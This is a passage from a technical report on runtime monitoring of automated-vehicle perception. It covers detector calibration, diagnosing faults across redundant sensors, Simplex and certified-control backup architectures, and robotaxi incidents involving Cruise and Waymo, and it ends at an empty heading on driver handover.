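Scores can also be too low, particularly for people who occupy only a few pixels. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied infrared images from drones, in which the smallest people are about 4 pixels wide and 12 high. If the detector's box is off by 2 pixels horizontally and 1 vertically, its intersection over union with the labelled box is only 0.30, so the usual rule counts it as wrong. Among detections that failed this rule and could not be confused with another person, 84% passed a test based on the distance between the boxes. Training a detector to match its scores to the usual rule therefore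 lowered its scores for good detections and made its calibration worse. Whether a score is right depends partly on what the developers count as a correct detection.

A bigger problem for safety is that the usual calibration error leaves out missed objects. If a detector correctly reports only one of ten pedestrians, with a score of 1.0, its calibration error is zero. Park and colleagues found that choosing a threshold by this measure tends to discard almost every detection. They propose averaging over the labelled objects instead, so that each missed object counts as a full error. This is a better way to compare detectors before use, but it cannot run in the car because it needs labels.

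Developers can try to control misses by choosing a detection threshold that meets a target miss rate. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) did this in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, with a target of at most 20%. A threshold set on clear daytime images gave a miss rate of 28 to 36% at night. Lower thresholds for night images brought the rate back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. The car must also select the right threshold for the conditions, and the team's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog.

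### Noticing a fault and locating it

With a second sensor, the monitor can compare the detector's output with another source. Antonante and colleagues give a general method for working out what such comparisons can establish. They divide a perception system into modules, such as a camera detector and a lidar detector, and list the failure modes of each module and its output, such as missing an object, reporting one that isn't there or putting one in the wrong place. Tests then check whether outputs are plausible or consistent with each other. Fault detection means establishing that at least one failure mode is present, and fault identification means establishing which ones are.

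In the smallest case, the camera detector reports nobody, the lidar detector reports an object in the lane, and a single test compares them.

| What is wrong | Result of the test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Pass |
| The camera detector has missed a real object | Fail |
| The lidar detector has reported an object that is not there | Fail |
| Both detectors have missed the same object | Pass |

When a test that compares the camera and lidar detectors fails, it shows that one of them is wrong but not which one. The car should brake if the camera detector has missed an obstacle and drive on if the lidar detector has reported a false one. It could brake in both cases, but then every false lidar detection would stop the car. A passed test doesn't prove that the car is safe either, because the test also passes when both detectors miss the same person.

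Antonante and colleagues call a system κ-diagnosable if its test results always identify every fault when there are at most κ faults at once. This is possible only if no two sets of up to κ faults can produce the same results. With two detectors and one test, a camera fault and a lidar fault produce the same result, so κ is 0.

Adding a radar detector and comparing all three detectors in pairs raises κ to 1, because each single fault produces its own pattern of disagreement. If only the camera detector is wrong, for example, it disagrees with the other two, which agree with each other. More generally, under the conditions of a theorem from work on multiprocessor computers, faults can be located only if fewer than half of the parts that can fail are faulty. Locating two simultaneous faults by comparing detectors in pairs therefore takes at least five detectors.

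With three detectors, an error shared by two can be worse than no answer, because a majority vote would accept it. If the camera and lidar detectors both miss a pedestrian whom the radar detects, the outputs look the same as they would if the radar had made a false detection, so the vote would discard the only correct output.

Something similar happened in a simulation of a deer crossing the road. At first the radar detected the deer and the camera detector did not. The monitor, which had learned from earlier runs how likely different faults were, correctly identified the camera detector as faulty. Then the deer left the radar's field of view. For a few metres the camera and lidar detectors both missed it, so their outputs agreed and the alarm stopped while the car was still heading for the deer.

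The team also analysed Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They gave it 18 tests, which compare six pairs of outputs for three types of error. How many faults these can locate depends on how reliable the tests are:

- If a test always fails when either output is wrong, the system can locate up to five faults.
- If a test may pass when both outputs are wrong in the same way, it can locate three.
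- If a test may pass whenever something is wrong, there is no guarantee for even one.

The last kind is the easiest to build. For example, the team's test for missed objects compares only the number of obstacles that two modules report. If the camera detector misses a pedestrian but reports a signpost that isn't there, the counts match and the test passes. A separate position test may still catch the error, but only if the false signpost is at least 2.5 metres from the pedestrian.

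How often detectors fail together is therefore crucial, and there are good reasons to expect shared failures. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's 1986 finding that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. In theory, this is because some inputs are hard for every version. A half-hidden person in the dark is presumably hard for any camera detector, especially if the detectors learned from similar images. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes measuring the overlap in errors as the average proportion of errors on an image that all the detectors share. If the overlap is small, at least one detector is usually right, but the monitor still has to work out which one.

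Using different kinds of sensor reduces the overlap in their failures but does not remove it. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) cites earlier work showing that reflective and transparent objects are hazards for both cameras and lidar. Software can also freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines it, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that combining sensors may not protect against such faults.

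A machine can sometimes tell possible faults apart by moving. The method in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) predicts what the perception system would output under each possible fault, and uses the robot's control commands to make these predictions easier to distinguish. A slow robot can shift a little and look again, but a car at 50 km/h has much less room to do this.

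### What each extra frame costs

Waiting for more frames makes a monitor's output more reliable, because many false alarms disappear after a frame or two. But at ten frames a second and 50 km/h, the car travels about 1.4 metres during each extra frame. The car in the earlier example could travel about 12 metres before it had to brake for the pedestrian stepping out from behind the van.

Suppose a monitor compares two sensors, and they disagree for no good reason in an illustrative 5% of frames. The table shows what happens if the monitor waits for several disagreements in a row before raising an alarm. The last column assumes that false disagreements come in runs, with a 90% chance that each is followed by another.

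| Disagreements in a row | Distance travelled while waiting | Distance left before the car must brake | Time between false alarms, independent frames | Time between false alarms, errors in runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 12 m | 2 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 3 | 2.8 m | 9.2 m | 14 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 5 | 5.6 m | 6.4 m | 4 days | 30 seconds |
| 9 | 11.1 m | 0.9 m | 1,700 years | 46 seconds |

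If the frames are independent, waiting for five of them seems well worth the distance the car travels in that time. If a wet road or a low sun causes the same false disagreement in frame after frame, the car travels just as far during the wait, but the extra frames help very little. The 12 metres must also cover the distance the car travels while the software processes the images and starts braking.

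Once the margin is gone, further delay quickly becomes dangerous. With constant braking, the speed at impact is

impact speed = initial speed × √(distance by which braking starts too late ÷ full braking distance).

A car that needs 14 metres to stop will hit the pedestrian at about 16 km/h if it starts braking one frame too late, and at 27 km/h if it starts three frames too late. The first late frame adds the most to the impact speed because a braking car loses the most speed per metre in the last metre or two before it stops.

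Some monitors look for a tracked object that suddenly vanishes, which can take even longer. In Salvi and colleagues' stopped-car example, a monitor that reacts only when the tracker drops the car has five frames, or half a second, before a crash is unavoidable. If it waits three frames for confirmation, two remain. Such a monitor also cannot help with a pedestrian who was never tracked.

The deer simulation allowed far more time than the case of the pedestrian behind the van, who is in the car's path less than two seconds after she appears. In the simulation, the first alarm came 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car was travelling at about 30 km/h and needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Antonante and colleagues ran their tests every 0.3 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h covers more than 4 metres in that time.

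A monitor can avoid some of the delay by using frames it has already received instead of waiting for new ones. Yatbaz and colleagues increased their monitor's input from one lidar frame to eight, which covered 3.5 seconds at the two frames a second in their data. At a setting that caught 95% of the frames with a miss, false alarms fell from 83% to 77% of good frames. But if a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked van half a second ago, only the last one or two frames show her.

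## Why perception has no simple backup to switch to

Even if a monitor flagged every missed detection in time, the system would still need something to switch to. Where control software is complex, as in aircraft, engineers often add a simpler, thoroughly checked controller. It can take over because it receives the same measurements as the complex one. When an obstacle detector misses a person, however, both controllers receive wrong measurements.

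### How the Simplex architecture works

This backup usually takes the form of the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered. It has an advanced controller, a simple controller and a switch between them. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the same idea. A complex controller flies the aircraft, and a second controller, based on the control rules of the older 747, keeps it within the limits of that earlier design.

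Designers build such a system in five steps:

1. They describe the machine's situation by a few numbers, called its state. For a car, these might be its speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead.
2. They define a safe region, a set of states that excludes accidents.
3. They write a simple controller and verify it, by mathematical proof or exhaustive testing.
4. They work out the recovery region, the smaller set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the machine inside the safe region.
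5. They program the switch to compare the current state with the boundary of the recovery region, and to hand over to the simple controller before the machine crosses it.

The advanced controller can then be as complicated as its designers like, because the switch takes over before its mistakes can cause an accident.

Suppose the simple controller only brakes hard. A car at 50 km/h needs 14 metres to stop, so at that speed the recovery region contains every distance above 14 metres. At 25 km/h, the limit is 3.5 metres. If the switch checks the state ten times a second, the faster car travels 1.4 metres between checks, so the switch must hand over control while at least 15.4 metres remain.

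### The input that both controllers share

In this example, the switch needs the distance to the nearest obstacle. If the detector misses a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and reports a van 80 metres ahead, the switch receives a distance of 80 metres. That distance is well inside the recovery region, so the advanced controller keeps control. A backup could brake hard without a camera, but the switch would still need one to determine when to start braking. A backup that steered would also plan its route from the same faulty list of obstacles.

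The standard notation makes this problem easy to overlook. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), for example, writes both controllers as functions of the state *x*, which doesn't show where *x* comes from. Jackson and colleagues point out that the software that turns sensor data into the state lies outside the safety controller, even in designs with duplicate sensors. It therefore belongs to the trusted base, the set of components that must all work for the system to be safe. In a car, the trusted base would include the neural network that the designers could not verify.

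Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, found the same assumption while studying radio networks. Every version of the Simplex guarantee the paper covers assumes that the switch reads either the true state or an estimate with random errors of limited size. A missed pedestrian fits neither case, because the error in the distance can be as large as the sensor's range and may persist for many frames.

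In a later version, the Neural Simplex architecture, the advanced controller can be a neural network. A simple controller takes over when the network is about to do something unsafe. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the simple controller also passes some information back to the network to reduce unnecessary takeovers. This design protects against a network that chooses a bad action based on a correct description of the situation, but not against a network that produces a wrong description.

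Ferreira and colleagues think adapting Neural Simplex to perception would be highly valuable but difficult. For many tasks, designers do not know how to build a simple controller that works without using machine learning to estimate the state. Systems that rely on cameras therefore tend to hand control back to a human or brake hard, and neither is always safe.

### A backup with its own perception

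A laser scanner without a neural network would give the backup its own, simpler perception, but it could not distinguish a pedestrian from a vehicle. In Ferreira and colleagues' emergency braking example, the backup would therefore have to stop for everything.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim et al., 2022) argues that a backup can avoid obstacles without classifying them. A path is free of collisions if it stays outside the total area that the obstacles cover, and this area is the same however they are classified. The argument holds if the software knows where the obstacles will be. It has to predict this for moving obstacles, and a pedestrian and a car in the same place are likely to move differently. The paper's guarantee therefore covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away.

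Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, designed a fuller backup for a car, with its own sensors, analysis and planning. They said which part of the system should handle a broken component, but left open which part should handle errors that a perception system makes while all its components are working, such as missed detections. They write that simpler and more cautious perception in the backup might catch some of these errors but might also cause new hazards through false detections.

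### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

Jackson and colleagues turned this difficulty into a general argument. They say that a monitor for an automated car should have three properties:

- **Verifiable:** it is small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing.
- **Tolerant:** it intervenes only when the main system's proposed action would be a safety risk.
- **Sensitive:** it prevents accidents across a wide range of typical conditions, rather than only making them less severe.

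A monitor can have any two of three properties. It can be verifiable, sensitive enough to intervene before a crash, or tolerant enough not to intervene needlessly. A monitor that never lets the car move is verifiable and sensitive, and one that never intervenes is verifiable and tolerant. Automatic emergency braking with radar is not sensitive enough, because it may brake too late to prevent a crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe driving, can be both tolerant and sensitive when it uses the car's full perception system, but that system is probably too complex to verify. To have all three properties, a monitor would need perception good enough to distinguish real dangers from harmless objects, yet simple enough to verify.

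Their main example is a lidar monitor in falling snow. Some laser pulses bounce off nearby snowflakes, so the scan contains points close to the car even when the road is empty. A simple monitor could count the close points and brake if they exceed a fixed share of the scan. Suppose snow produces 8% of the points and a motorcycle ahead would add another 6%. A 5% limit would stop the car on an empty road, and a 15% limit would let it hit the motorcycle. A 10% limit would work in this snowfall, but if lighter snow produced only 2% of the points, the motorcycle would bring the total to 8% and the monitor would not brake. The monitor could filter out the snowflakes first, but then the filter would need verifying too.

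Jackson and colleagues do not prove that the three properties are incompatible. They write that the properties "seem" incompatible, and they do not define how tolerant or how sensitive a monitor has to be. The snow example rules out one crude rule but leaves open whether another simple rule could work. Their own snow filter is fairly simple too. It removes points that have few neighbours, and a programmer could probably prove that the code does this correctly. But that proof would not show that a point with few neighbours is a snowflake rather than part of a thin branch. The main obstacle is therefore the lack of an exact specification of a snowflake, which better proof tools would not supply.

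### How far a simple monitor can get

*Perception Simplex* provides a good test of the argument, because its monitor is simple and has its own perception. The monitor follows each column of lidar points upwards from the road and marks an obstacle where the slope between points changes by more than 10 degrees. Since the rule is geometric, the team could calculate how tall an obstacle must be for certain detection at each distance. From this they derived a maximum safe speed:

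safe speed = √((a × L)² + 2 × a × D) − a × L

Here *a* is the car's deceleration, *L* is the delay before it brakes, and *D* is the distance at which detection is certain, minus a small margin. In the team's simulation, the car decelerated at 7.5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.01 seconds, and the obstacle was 0.75 metres high. The safe speed was 17.7 metres per second, or about 64 km/h, which corresponds to a *D* of about 21 metres.

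Within these limits, the method worked well. In 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo, 7,565 objects posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison confirmed that the method had detected 7,402 of them. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the method had detected these too, and that the mismatches came from inaccurate labels or from one vehicle split into two boxes. In simulation, when the team deleted an obstacle from the main system's output, a car travelling below the safe speed did as well as one that braked from the first moment.

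Snow, rain and fog break the assumption that every laser pulse returns from the first solid object it meets. Bansal and colleagues estimate that lidar range falls tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog. For the simulated lidar, which has a range of 100 metres in clear air, their formula gives a safe speed of about 44 km/h in haze. In dense fog its range would be 1 metre, too short to detect the road from its height of 2.3 metres. The proof also leaves out the steps that remove false detections, so it provides little evidence of whether the monitor is tolerant.

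The follow-up, *Synergistic Simplex*, measured this drawback in simulation. The researchers parked an obstacle in the lane next to the car's and hid it from the learned driving system. The car could safely drive past, and without a monitor it finished all ten runs. With the *Perception Simplex* monitor it finished only one, because the monitor had no information about the lanes and kept braking. When the monitor also received lane positions from the learned system, the car finished seven. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without a monitor and stopped every time with either version of the monitor.

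Relying on a neural network made the monitor more tolerant. Bansal and colleagues prove that the new design keeps the original guarantee if lane detection is correct and its result does not depend on obstacle detection. They compare these conditions to the assumption, made in any such design, that the brakes work. But low sun can make lane detection and obstacle detection fail at the same time, even if neither uses the other's output. The new design is then riskier than the old one, as their analysis confirms.

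These experiments support Jackson and colleagues' argument as it applies to present sensors and algorithms. A simple monitor comes close to having all three properties when the weather is clear, the obstacles are stationary, and the lanes are known. Neither design offers a guarantee in falling snow or when a pedestrian steps into the road.

### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues propose a design called certified control, which keeps perception out of the monitor. The main system has to supply evidence that the road is clear, and a small checker checks whether the evidence is good enough. Without valid evidence, the checker blocks the proposed action or replaces it with a safer one, so an empty list of obstacles is not enough for the car to continue. The press with the light curtain follows the same principle, since it runs only while light reaches the receiver.

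The main system sends the evidence in a certificate, which contains the proposed action, selected sensor readings and, if needed, an interpretation of them, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The sensor cryptographically signs each reading, so the main system can choose which readings to send but cannot invent or change them.

Lidar suits this method because each reading is physical evidence of free space. If a laser pulse returns from 30 metres away, nothing solid blocked that line over the first 30 metres. In snow, the process works as follows:

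1. The main system removes the points it takes for snowflakes and arranges the others in horizontal rows.
2. It sends these rows to the checker with the boundaries of the lane and the car's stopping distance.
3. The checker confirms that no point is closer than the stopping distance.
4. It confirms that the points extend across the whole width and height of the lane's cross-section.
5. It confirms that no gap between neighbouring points or rows is larger than a fixed limit.

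Suppose the limits allow gaps of 20 centimetres horizontally and 30 centimetres vertically. Any obstacle within the stopping distance that is both wider and taller than these gaps would have blocked the laser pulse from reaching at least one of the points, so a certificate that passes all the checks rules out such an obstacle.

The checker does not need to identify snow. If the main system mistakes a branch for snow and removes its points, the certificate fails because of the gap left behind. It also fails if the system keeps those points, because they are too close. Removing the points from real snowflakes leaves small, scattered gaps that the remaining points can usually cover. In a white-out, too few points remain and the car has to stop.

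The checker no longer depends on the complex software for safety, but it still needs that software to avoid needless stops. For example, a software bug could prevent the main system from assembling a good certificate on an empty road, and the car would stop.

### The model-car experiments

The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale model racing car with a lidar scanner and a camera. They dropped paper confetti in front of the car to imitate snow, and the checker accepted the certificate when the road behind the confetti was clear. They then hung up plastic cables to represent fallen branches and altered the main system so that it wrongly removed them as snow. The checker rejected the certificate because of the gaps. These were demonstrations, and the paper does not give rates of false alarms or missed obstacles.

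The checker had 32 lines of code and the main system's part had 2,162, almost 70 times as many. This ratio somewhat overstates the checker's advantage, because all but 98 of the 2,162 lines belonged to two general-purpose software libraries. The team's own 98 lines were only about three times as many as the checker's. But library code can contain errors too, and a conventional monitor that filtered snow in this way would have had to include that code in the trusted base.

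The checker was short enough for the researchers to prove by hand that its code followed the specification. They also proved that the specification rules out obstacles above the size limits, and confirmed the central step by computer for up to 99 points. The proof applies to a slightly tidier version of the program than the car runs, although they say the two behave identically.

Two parts of the design were missing. The car could not measure its speed accurately, so the checker always used the stopping distance for top speed. The lidar also did not sign its readings. In a separate timing test, signing and checking 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds with a secret key shared by the sensor and the checker, and about half a second with RSA, a common public-key method.

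### What the checker still has to trust

Certified control removes the main perception system from the trusted base, but the lidar, checker, low-level controls, brakes and steering remain in it. Also, if the main system puts the lane in the wrong place, a valid certificate can show that the wrong strip of road is clear.

The certificate also does not cover tall, thin objects such as a narrow pole, which can fit between two columns of points. Because the laser cannot classify objects, the checker still cannot distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size.

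The checker has a more serious gap in handling moving people. It evaluates each certificate separately, and the lidar certificate covers only the lane at one moment. The pedestrian in the earlier example starts 3 metres to the side of the car's path, so a certificate for the lane would remain valid until she was almost in front of the car and it was too late to stop. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding rules for crossing traffic to the certificates, but the checker would then need evidence of where she was going as well as where she was.

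### Why camera evidence is harder

A single lidar point shows that the line from the sensor to that point is free, but a single camera pixel records only a colour, which could belong to the road, a grey coat or the side of a van. The main system therefore cannot select pixels to prove that nobody is in the road, as it can with lidar points.

Jackson and colleagues tested camera certificates on lane markings. The main system sends the checker a certificate containing the image and two curves marking what it identifies as the lane edges. The checker tests whether the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, then uses traditional image processing to check whether they match bright lines or edges in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the checker caught several wrong lane detections, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds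 without the checker's help. It also rejected correct lanes when other cars hid the markings or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.5 metres.

A streak of sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane marking and might pass both tests. The team therefore added lidar points to show that the lines lay on the ground. In an experiment with one line of tape raised on a platform, the checker correctly rejected the certificate. But the checker had to rely on the main system's estimate of where the ground was, because the method for finding the ground was too complex to verify easily.

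Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, applied the idea to signs in railway yards. The German signs for "stop" and "track free" both contain two semicircles, at different angles. A neural network finds a sign and draws a box around it, and a checker measures the shapes and angles inside the box. On 28,283 artificially composed images, networks of different sizes made between 3,545 and 5,944 false detections. The checker reduced these to three or fewer, but it also rejected 10 to 15% of the correct detections. Roßbach and Leuschel had not yet verified the checker.

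This works because a sign has a prescribed shape, and because the dangerous error is reporting a "track free" sign that isn't there. When the system has to detect people, the dangerous error is usually a missed detection, which leaves the checker no box to examine. A later railway demonstrator in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) therefore uses certified control only against false detections. For missed detections, it relies on a separate formal model of how the train should move.

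### Developments since 2025

Researchers are still extending Simplex, but mostly for control. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes two systems with learned components and notes that designers must develop a new switching rule for each use. An October 2026 research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still recommends a Simplex-style switch for learned systems, and lists uncertain perception as one reason testing and verification before use are not enough.

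The practice of having a simple program check what a complex one proposes has also spread to robot planning. In *Planning to Stop* (2026), which cites certified control, a checker examines a robot's planned movements and the stop that ends them. Its guarantee applies to a real robot only if the plan's enclosures are valid, meaning that these bounds contain what they are supposed to contain.

*Synergistic Simplex* also tested communication in the other direction, from the monitor to the main system. When the monitor found an obstacle that the main system had missed, it passed on the position so that the planner could try another route before the monitor braked. In a second simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs this way instead of stopping behind the obstacle. It succeeded only when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the point where the monitor had to brake.

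## When stopping, braking or handing over is unsafe

Under certified control, the car stops or takes a safer action when it lacks good evidence that the road is clear. This assumes that designers know which action is safer. The usual options are braking hard, stopping in the lane, pulling over, handing control to a person, or treating every unidentified object as a person. Each is safe in some situations and dangerous in others, and the car often needs working perception to tell which situation it is in.

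### When braking is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a person is in the car's path. If the car brakes and nobody is there, the harm is C_brake. If it drives on and somebody is there, the harm is C_miss. The expected harm is (1 − p) × C_brake from braking and p × C_miss from driving on, so the car should brake when

p > C_brake ÷ (C_brake + C_miss).

Suppose, for illustration, that hitting a person counts as 1,000 units of harm and an unneeded stop on an empty road counts as 1. Stopping is then justified when the probability that a person is ahead exceeds 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. If another car is following closely, an unneeded stop might count as 100, and the threshold rises to 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%.

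Suppose that a monitor raises 100 false alarms for every real one, so that p after an alarm is about 1%. On the empty road, braking at all 101 alarms causes 100 units of harm and prevents 1,000. With the other car close behind, it causes 10,000 units and prevents the same 1,000. Neither 0.1% nor 9% is therefore a cautious threshold in both situations. With the other car close behind, a car that brakes whenever p is at least 0.1% causes ten times the harm it prevents, while on the empty road, a car that waits until p reaches 9% accepts ten times the harm it avoids.

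The rule is also a little too favourable to braking, because it assumes that braking always saves the pedestrian and does no harm when she is really there. If the car behind would hit the braking car whether or not she is there, the threshold with close traffic rises from 9% to 10%. If the car brakes so late that it prevents only half the harm to her, the threshold under the original rule is about 17%.

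The car needs both p and C_brake to apply the rule. A detector's confidence score is a poor substitute for p, and a missed pedestrian may have no score at all. C_brake depends on conditions such as the traffic behind, the state of the road and the room to either side, which the car also has to perceive. When its perception fails, the car may therefore have the wrong threshold as well as the wrong probability.

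### Braking hard and slowing down

C_brake can change sharply when the gap between cars changes by a few metres. If two cars are travelling at 50 km/h and both can brake at 7 metres per second squared, a following driver who takes 1.2 seconds to react needs a gap of about 17 metres to avoid hitting the first car when it brakes hard. With a gap of 20 metres, an unneeded stop does little more than startle people, but with 10 metres, the second car hits the first at a speed difference of about 30 km/h.

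Hard braking is a good default when the road behind is clear and the car can stop in a straight line. In Tempe, Uber's software suppressed hard braking for one second to avoid stopping unnecessarily for false alarms.

Slowing down gently does less harm if the alarm is false, and it gives the car more time to look again. But it only helps if the car then does the right thing. In April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi entered a flooded lane in San Antonio during extreme weather. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that the software could recognise standing water on faster roads and slow down for it, but still let the car drive in. In this case the software had recognised the hazard, but its response was too weak. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

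### Pulling over: the Cruise crash of 2023

Pulling over takes a car out of the way of traffic, so on a busy road it seems better than stopping in the lane. But the car has to move to pull over, and to do that safely it must detect what is around and underneath it. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a robotaxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, pulled over with a woman trapped under it.

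Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from a law firm's investigation report, which Cruise had commissioned, and the partly redacted technical analysis that accompanied it. He advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible.

At 9:29 p.m., the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

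| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 22 km/h |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | Rising |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking | 28 km/h |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software drops her track | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead | 30 km/h |
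| −0.41 | The software predicts a collision with "occupied space" | About 30 km/h |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 31 km/h |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her; the software registers a side impact | 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Falling |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 12 km/h |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop | Falling |
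| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good | 0 |

The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

The software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and almost two seconds before they collided, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for collisions between other road users. After the Nissan hit her, the software lost track of her and classified her as a pedestrian only intermittently. It had no way to infer that someone who had just been hit a few feet away was probably still nearby.

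When the pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane, immediate braking would have avoided any contact. The software took about half a second to command braking, and in that time the robotaxi covered more than 4 of the 6.6 metres between them. It had slowed by less than 1 km/h by the time of the impact. The robotaxi braked because an object it had not reliably classified was in the road ahead, and its designers had programmed it to presume that such an object might be a person. Koopman counts this presumption among the things that went right. In his shorter *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he relates the delay to the trade-off between responding quickly to real obstacles and avoiding phantom braking, which is hard braking for something that isn't there.

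The car's next mistake was to move again after it had stopped, which injured the woman a second time. At the moment of impact, the car's own body hid much of her from its lidar. Without a reliable track of her position, the software classified the frontal collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull out of the lane after a side impact to reach a minimal risk condition, and an error in its map also contributed to the decision to move. The car set off a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman 20 feet (6 metres).

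The robotaxi had requested help from its remote assistance centre but did not wait for a reply, and it was already moving when staff in Arizona connected, within five seconds of the impact. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

A check for excessive wheel slip finally stopped the car. Her body was holding the vehicle back, so a front wheel spun, and the software treated this as a fault in the car's ability to move. Without that check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres). This conventional fault response worked even though the software never recognised the cause of the spin. The investigation found no hardware or software failure that could have triggered a fail-safe switch earlier.

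The woman survived with severe injuries. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because the state's motor vehicle department said the company had not told it about the dragging. Cruise also recalled 950 vehicles.

Koopman argues that a car should not move after such a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it. Waiting briefly for remote staff would be worthwhile even if the car blocked a lane. He suggests that Cruise may have programmed the quick pull-over because the city and the public had criticised its cars for blocking traffic, though the investigation does not give this reason. Pulling over is safe when the car has hit nothing and can confirm that its path to the kerb is clear. The Cruise software had misidentified the collision, so it could not determine whether either condition was met.

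### Stopping in the lane: San Francisco, December 2025

Two years later, in the same city, Waymo's cars caused trouble by stopping to wait for human advice. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they may go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that requests backed up and cars stood waiting in the road.

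During San Francisco's December power outage, some Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). One car could account for several stoppages. Waymo had just over 800 cars in the whole Bay Area, according to *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs).

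People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that stopped Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. In at least one case, emergency staff waited on hold with the company for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

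Remote help works when cars need it at different times. Waymo told a San Francisco city hearing in March 2026 that about 70 people are on duty at any time to assist its entire fleet (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*). The fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles around the time of the power cut, or roughly 36 for each person. If 800 cars had asked for help at once and each answer had taken 30 seconds, all 70 people working without a break would have needed almost six minutes to reach the last car. The power cut made many cars ask for help at once, just as darkness or a low sun can make several detectors fail at once.

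Accounts differ on how much the mobile network contributed. CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the 5G network went down, and that most then pulled over and parked. Waymo attributes the delays to the surge in requests. Both problems arise because the cars rely on outside help during an event that also disrupts that help.

The cars had a workable rule for dark junctions, and the extra confirmation was meant to make it safer. They had not missed the traffic lights or failed to detect a person. A single car waiting a minute for an answer on a quiet night causes almost no disruption, but the same stop was much more disruptive when hundreds of cars were making it and fire engines needed the road. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman said that regulators should require proof that robotaxis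 could cope with an earthquake.

Waymo has since added a way to notify its whole fleet of a regional power outage, so that cars can cross dark junctions without requesting confirmation. This changes the cars' response by giving them outside information about the scene, but it does not help with hazards that nobody has reported.

Waymo's cars have also failed to stop when they should. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from the state's freeways after they repeatedly drove into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In one case, three cars entered a closed section near Burlingame. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June over similar incidents. A general instruction to stop more readily would have helped at the construction sites but made the December gridlock worse.

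### Handing control to the driver

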